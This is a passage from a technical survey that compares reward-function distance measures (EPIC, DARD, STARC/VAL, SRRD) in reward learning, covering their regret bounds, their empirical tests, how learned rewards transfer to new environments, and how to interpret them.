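The term ‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the numbers in R₁. K must be large enough that, for every move, K times the move's share of the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that move at any given step. If the distribution gives little weight to a move that one of the policies makes often, K is large and the limit is weak. The limit is also weak for ordinary coverage, since with a discount factor of 0.9, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of 1.6 times K‖R₁‖₂.

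Skalse and colleagues extend this result to any pair of policies, but object to measuring regret against ‖R₁‖₂. They argue for comparing a loss with how much return there was to gain, which is the difference between the best and worst possible returns. This range can be small even when the numbers in the reward are very large.

For example, suppose again that finishing leads through a left or right exit with equal probability. We add 1,000 to both the original reward and its negative for the left exit, and subtract 1,000 from both for the right. These changes average zero, so the two rewards still rank all plans in opposite orders. But the large numbers dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.001. The limit still holds because ‖R₁‖₂ is now in the hundreds, but that makes it too loose to be of much use. VAL averages over the exits first, so the changes cancel and the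 distance is 2, the maximum.

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have in a given environment. It is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·d(R₁, R₂)·(max J₁ − min J₁).

It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies of this kind loses at least L·d(R₁, R₂)·(max J₁ − min J₁). If a distance is sound, the possible regret is small whenever the distance is small, and completeness adds the converse.

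They prove that every STARC distance has both properties and that EPIC has neither. Two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret limit for DARD. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD is not complete in some environments because it still uses impossible moves.

Gleave and colleagues had already explained why a distance that ignores the environment can't give a lower limit on regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by using the transition probabilities. When the agent can't influence the next state, every action has an advantage of zero under these rewards, so VAL turns them all into the same one.

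Any two distances that are sound and complete in the same environment agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues say that, in this sense, we should not expect to improve significantly on STARC. The constants still matter in practice, because a small distance guarantees little if the constant U is large.

### How well the distances predict behaviour

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards with several methods, measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, and trained new policies on it. They then repeated the training in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Training on the true reward gave returns of −5.2 in the first maze and −6.6 in the second, where returns closer to zero are better.

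| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
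| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones under all three coverage distributions, and the results carried over to the second maze. The researchers designed the last reward to fool the method. It matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so the problem showed up only under the mixture.

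Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC could rank learned rewards wrongly. In a simulation of a robot arm, a policy trained on a reward learned from labels had a return of 82.3, while one trained on a reward learned from comparisons had a return of 32.8. With coverage from random moves, EPIC put the worse reward closer to the true reward (0.165) than the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, but this gap is small given the large difference in return. In a second simulation, with bouncing balls as obstacles, the reward learned from labels led to better policies than the true reward did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.028 under DARD and 0.690 under EPIC.

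DARD works poorly when an agent takes very small steps and the reward changes smoothly, because neighbouring moves then have almost the same reward and DARD mostly compares noise.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. When EPIC, DARD and VAL used the same measures of size and distance, their correlations with regret were 0.778, 0.782 and 0.856, respectively. Adding up absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. The choice of measures mattered much more for EPIC, and one combination reduced its correlation to 0.052.

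These environments were small enough for exact calculation. In the robot-arm simulation, the researchers had to estimate VAL from samples, and they got a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance is 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the right order, with the negative of the true reward furthest away at 1.71. In large environments, estimated distances may therefore be useful for ranking rewards even when they are too inaccurate to use on their own.

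### Comparing rewards from incomplete data

Sometimes a researcher has only a list of recorded moves and their rewards. The list then lacks many of the rewards that EPIC averages. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect of missing data in an example with eight states. They shaped the same reward with 1,000 random potentials and calculated EPIC's canonical reward for one move, which should be the same for every potential. It was the same with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

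Their alternative, the *sparsity resilient reward distance* (SRRD), averages only over states that follow each other in the data. Let S₁ be the states that follow s′, S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all the starting states in the data, and S₄ those that follow S₃. A formula like EPIC's would start with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, ·, S₁) − R(s, ·, S₂) − γR(S₃, ·, S₄)].

With these different groups of states, the potentials no longer cancel, and γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) is left over on average. SRRD therefore adds four more terms,

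E[γ²R(S₁, ·, S₅) − γR(S₂, ·, S₆) + γR(S₃, ·, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, ·, S₅)],

where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. These remove the leftover potentials, and their own new potentials cancel in pairs.

Two of the added terms need moves that may be missing from the data, so some shaping can remain. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much remains, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limit is M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that moves of the kind found in the data are almost never missing.

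The researchers also tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from, by matching it to the most similar rewards from known agents. In the video game StarCraft II, using the game's own scores, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. Across 28 combinations of setting and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest when the researchers had deliberately added potential shaping.

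Nyanhongo and colleagues did not include STARC in these tests. They object that calculating a value function can take almost as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances are supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues had already argued that VAL needs the value of only one fixed policy, which can be as simple as acting at random. Calculating that value still requires access to the environment, so VAL doesn't help someone who has only a list of recorded moves.

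### Recent uses of EPIC

Newer work has mostly applied EPIC instead of replacing it. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward for robots by minimising its EPIC distance. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check rewards from models that process both images and text, and finds that fine-tuning brings these rewards closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

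*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports a larger test with less encouraging results. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and then revises the code. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from four such systems had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But within this range, the distance did not predict how well the trained policies performed. The rank correlation was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four others. Revising the code improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's.

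Several things could explain this. The rewards were all fairly close to the benchmark's, so there was less variation to detect than in the maze, where the distances ran from 0.03 to 0.9. The coverage came only from a competent policy's moves, like the expert's moves that failed to reveal the mirage. EPIC also ignores potential shaping by design, and shaping can greatly affect how much a policy learns in limited training time. A small EPIC distance is better evidence about which behavior a reward favors than about how easily an agent can learn from it.

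### Small errors on the training data

Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on data like its training data. This error can be very low even for a reward that leads to the worst possible behaviour.

Suppose a learned reward for the A–B example is right except that it gives 5 for going back from B to A, when the true reward is 0. If only one in 1,000 moves in the data is from B to A, the mean squared error is 25/1,000 = 0.025. But under the learned reward, looping is worth 4.5/0.19 = 23.7, so an agent trained on it loops forever and has a regret of 1.8. Half of the agent's moves are then from B to A, so the mean squared error over all its moves is 12.5. If the move were rarer in the original data, the measured error would be smaller, but the regret would be the same.

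Skalse and colleagues give this as the reason a test set is not enough. Optimising a reward changes which moves the agent makes, and test results are unreliable for moves the test set hardly contains. EPIC's limit on regret reflects the same problem through K, which would have to be at least 1,000 here.

A low error does limit regret if the data contain enough of every move. If each move makes up at least a fraction q of the data and the mean squared error is e, each reward is wrong by at most √(e/q). Expected returns are then wrong by at most √(e/q)/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most twice that. In the example, guaranteeing a regret below 0.8 would require a mean squared error below 0.0000016, about 16,000 times smaller than the one measured.

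### Training a policy or counting correct pairs

The most direct alternative to a distance is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it does under the true one. This tests what a developer usually cares about, including how easily an agent can learn from the reward. But it takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward.

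A good result can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers the first of three destinations to the second, and the second to the third. An agent that has learned to prefer the first, then the third, then the second will go to the right place while the first is reachable, but will choose the user's least preferred destination when it isn't. The AIRL rewards in the maze had a similar fault. The policies trained alongside them did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed.

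Distances and policy tests both depend on comparing with the right reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched all nine and judged them unnatural. Scripted policies earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A learned reward at a distance of zero from this benchmark would have encouraged the same behaviour.

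For language models there is usually no true reward to compare with, so developers often rely on a reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs, which ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, one reward model might give a good, a fair and an awful response scores of 1, 0 and −1, while another gives them 1, 0.99 and −1. The two models are equally accurate because they rank the responses in the same order, but the Pearson distance between their scores is 0.26 if the language model gives the three responses equally often.

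*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, finds that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n selection. For training with reinforcement learning, it concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that developers copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results in training.

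For a language model, with the prompt as the state, the response as the action and the reference model as π, VAL simply subtracts from each score the average score of the reference model's responses to that prompt. Developers could compare two reward models by the correlation between these centred scores, which would take the sizes of the gaps between scores into account. This comparison would suit training and best-of-n selection but not filtering across prompts, because the averages it removes are the part of the score that *Poolwise* found useful.

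## Which parts of a learned reward say nothing about behaviour?

Suppose a program has learned a reward for the agent that moves between states A and B. The discount factor is still 0.9. Finishing takes the agent through a left or right exit with equal probability. A third state, C, has one action, which leads to B, but the agent cannot reach C.

| Move | Original reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
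| Stop, from A | 1 | 15 |
| Go, from A to B | 0 | 1 |
| Finish, left exit | 2 | 30 |
| Finish, right exit | 2 | 10 |
| Back, from B to A | 0 | 1 |
| C to B | 0 | 50 |

Under the learned reward, the best plan is still to go to B and finish, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Stopping is worth 15 and looping forever is worth 10, so the learned reward ranks the three plans correctly. Someone reading the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent should stop at once, that it should prefer the left exit, and that C is a very good place to be.

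### Stripping the table in four steps

Four steps remove everything that has no effect on this ranking.

1. **Drop the moves that the agent can't reach.** This removes the 50.
2. **Average over next states.** The agent can't choose its exit, so only the average reward for finishing matters, which is 20.
3. **Remove the potential.** The optimal values are 19 in A and 20 in B. For each move, add 0.9 times the value of the next state and subtract the value of the current one. Going back becomes 1 + 0.9 × 19 − 20 = −1.9.
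4. **Remove the scale.** Divide everything by the largest remaining number, ignoring its sign, which is 4.

| Move | Learned | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 15 | 15 | 15 | −4 | −1 |
| Go | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish, left | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish, right | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.9 | −0.475 |
| C to B | 50 | – | – | – | – |

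The original reward gives the same final column. Step 3 turns that reward into the advantages found earlier, −0.8 for stopping and −0.38 for going back, and dividing these by 0.8 gives −1 and −0.475. The best policy takes the actions whose advantage is zero.

How much to strip from the reward depends on its purpose. If only the best policy matters, the two negative numbers can be replaced with any other negative numbers. Step 4 removes too much, however, if the reward will be used to predict a noisily rational agent. With β = 1, such an agent stops in A about 2% of the time under the reward before step 4 and 27% of the time under the reward after it.

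### The remainder depends on a convention

Step 3 used the optimal values as the potential, but other choices are just as valid. Here are three versions of the learned reward before scaling. The second uses the values of a policy that picks each action half the time. The third uses the potential that minimises the sum of the absolute rewards.

| Move | Optimal values | Random policy's values | Smallest sum |
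|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −4 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Go | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Finish | 0 | 2.32 | 4.44 |
| Back | −1.9 | −2.32 | −1.06 |

The first version seems to punish stopping and the third seems to reward finishing, but they are forms of the same reward. In all three versions, going and finishing is worth 4 more than stopping. How much of the 15 for stopping counts as potential therefore depends on the convention. Only differences between the returns of plans that start in the same state stay the same whichever convention is used.

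### Changes that make the removed parts matter

Each step depended on the environment or on how the reward was used. The exits are the simplest example. The left exit gives 10 more than their average reward of 20, and the right exit gives 10 less. If both exits are equally likely, these differences cancel. If the left exit has a 90% chance, the differences average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8, and if the right exit has a 90% chance, they average −8.

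In each row of this table, one change makes the learned reward and the original disagree about the best plan.

| Change | Best plan, original reward | Best plan, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right exit has a 90% chance | Go and finish | Stop (15, against 11.8) |
| The discount factor is 0.6 | Go and finish | Stop (15, against 13) |
| A new action leads from A to C, with a reward of 0 | Go and finish | Circle through C, B and A for ever (169) |
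| A second reward pays 3 for stopping | Stop | Go and finish (19, against 18) |

The second row involves the potential, which cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. A new time limit can also stop it from cancelling. If every run ends after three steps, the value of looping falls from 10 to 2.71 under the learned reward, while it stays at 0 under the original. That doesn't change the best plan here, but it did in the earlier example with a potential of 5 at B.

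The last row involves only the scale. The learned reward is five times as large as the original, so a bonus of 3 has less effect when a designer adds it to the learned reward. The other removed parts still don't affect behaviour after a bonus is added, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same.

### Using a reward in a new environment

Developers often learn a reward in a simulation and then use it in the real world, where the transition probabilities differ slightly. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small difference can ruin the reward. Suppose the data determine the reward only up to S′-redistribution, as in step 2. Then, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, the learned reward could have any average in the new environment.

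The proof uses two equations. Let x and y be the learned rewards for the left and right exits. The training data require ½x + ½y = 20. If the left exit has a 51% chance in the new environment, we can also require 0.51x + 0.49y = −100. Equations built from two different lists of probabilities never contradict each other, so there is always a solution. Here it is x = −5,980 and y = 6,020. This reward fits the training data perfectly, but the expected reward for finishing falls from 20 to −100 when the chance of the left exit rises from 50% to 51%.

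Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. A reward of 1 for every move averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so both give the agent the same incentives. If the agent stops slipping, the first reward encourages moving right and the second discourages it. They prove a similar result for the discount factor. Adding 900 to the reward for one move and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next has no effect when γ = 0.9, but it raises the value of that route by 10 when γ = 0.89.

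The main condition of the theorem about transition probabilities is that the reward can depend on the next state. If it can depend only on the state and action, the agent gets the same reward for finishing whichever exit it takes, so reward can't be redistributed between exits.

The potential can still cause problems if the transition probabilities change, because it appears in this kind of reward as γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and the average E[Φ(s′)] depends on those probabilities. For example, under all three rewards for the engine problem, the predicted replacement rates are 10% for new engines and 50% for worn ones. Suppose a better design gives a new engine a 50% chance of still being new after each month it runs.

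| Prediction with the better engines | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New engines replaced | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Worn engines replaced | 55% | 57% | 50% |

Reward C predicts no change because it gives both kinds of engine the same value, so it makes no difference which kind the operator has next month.

### When a learned reward does transfer

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove two positive results for noisily rational experts and rewards of limited size that depend only on the state and action. A reward transfers to a new environment if the policy it produces there is nearly optimal under the true reward.

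In their first result, a reward learned from one expert transfers to environments with similar transition probabilities. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which requires rewards that depend on the next state and doesn't limit their size. A limit also matters in the example with the exits. If both rewards had to lie between 0 and 40, a change of one percentage point could move the average by at most 0.4.

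The second result is that a reward learned from two experts with the same reward in different environments transfers to every set of transition probabilities if the environments differ enough. The rank condition described earlier guarantees this with unlimited data, but not with finite data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two environments that satisfy the rank condition but in which actions have almost no effect on what happens next. The experts therefore act almost at random, and the negative of the true reward explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. The negative reward then leads to poor behaviour in a third environment where actions matter.

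They replace the condition with an angle. The potential-shaping terms of each environment form a flat space, like a line or a plane. From one expert's data, we can tell that the true reward lies close to one such space, and from a second expert's data, that it lies close to another. If the two spaces cross at a narrow angle, a small error in either can move the crossing point a long way. The guaranteed limit on the loss is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the spaces, so it is 33 times as large at 10° as at 60°.

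The guarantee is very loose in practice. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, one factor in the limit is e²⁰, or about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say the limits are for the worst case and may not be tight. They also tested the method on a grid with wind, using one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. When stronger winds made these two environments more different, the learned rewards worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped effects. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures transfer by the true reward lost, and takes the worst case over a set of possible environments.

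Stronger assumptions about the reward function can also help. Skalse and Abate note that if a reward function rewards only a single move, no other reward function of that form differs from it by potential shaping, so their result about discount factors does not apply. But this helps only if the true reward function has that form.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Economists often want to predict a *counterfactual*, meaning how people would respond to a new policy. They don't need the true reward if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when this happens. Its results carry over to inverse reinforcement learning because the usual models in the two fields are equivalent, as Kang shows.

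In one example from Kalouptsidi and her co-authors, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while active, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Behaviour alone can't determine all three amounts, so economists usually set one of them to zero. They simulated a firm with known costs, estimated the costs under two such assumptions, and then predicted the effect of two subsidies. The percentages are the chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is low.

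| | True model | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Entry without a subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All the models make the same prediction for the fixed subsidy, because it adds the same known amount to the payoff in each one, so they still differ only by potential shaping. Their predictions for the percentage subsidy differ, because 10% of the entry cost is a different amount in each model. When the estimated cost is negative, the subsidy acts as a tax, and the model predicts less entry instead of more.

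Predictions also hold if the new policy removes an option and changes nothing else. They generally don't hold if the policy changes the transition probabilities or gives one group the costs of another. A change in how demand fluctuates is an important exception. All the models agree in that case because the firm can't influence demand and the economist already knows the profit at each level of demand. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) also warns that setting one action's payoff to zero can bias predictions about new transition probabilities or discount factors.

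An analyst can often check whether behaviour is enough to support a prediction without finding the reward. The data leave only the anchor action's rewards undetermined, so behaviour is enough if the prediction stays the same whatever those rewards are. When a policy rescales payoffs or adds known amounts to them, as is common, the result of this test depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities. In John Rust's study of bus engines, the prediction of how many engines the operator would replace fails the test if the cost of replacement rises by a percentage, for instance because wages go up. That prediction needs something more than behaviour, such as Rust's assumption that a replacement costs the same at any mileage.

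Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Using land prices as extra evidence, they rejected that assumption. The old and new models still gave the same prediction for how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns. But for an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, the two models predicted responses in opposite directions.

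Even if the data don't determine a prediction exactly, they may still narrow it down. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate the range of outcomes that fit the data and show how mild assumptions can shrink it.

### Reading a learned reward

Developers may want to inspect a learned reward before they train an agent on it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest simplifying it first. Their method searches for the potential that makes the reward easiest to read and plots the result. One version minimises the average absolute reward to find a *sparse* reward, with most values close to zero, as in the third version of the A–B reward above. Another looks for a *smooth* reward, which changes little from one step to the next. The method uses only potential shaping,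 so the simplified reward has the same best policies as the learned one even if the transition probabilities change.

The first test used a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Adding potentials, either random or based on the distance to the goal, hid this simple pattern. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also worked on a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path.

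Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some on simulated comparisons and others with AIRL. On the grid, the rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, though the goal was somewhat easier to see. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward. In *mountain car*, a standard task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, the simplified rewards were noisy but much clearer than before.

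In mountain car, Jenner and Gleave's method removed the noise-free potentials they had added to the true reward, so the noise it left in the learned rewards was probably real error. Their evidence consists of plots, though, and they did not test whether the method helps people judge rewards more accurately. They also warn that an agent trained on the learned reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, because shaping affects learning.

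An agent won't necessarily go to a state with a high reward, even after the reward has been simplified. It may be unable to reach the state, as with C, or may get there only by chance, as with the left exit. It may also have to give up more later than it gains, as when it stops in A for 15 and misses the 20 for finishing. An inspector can check by comparing the best plan that visits the state with the best plan that avoids it, using the transition probabilities, discount factor and time limit that the agent will face. If the plan that visits the state has a higher return, an agent that maximises the reward will visit it. The size of the difference means little by itself because the reward's scale is arbitrary, but the inspector can compare it with other differences under the same reward.
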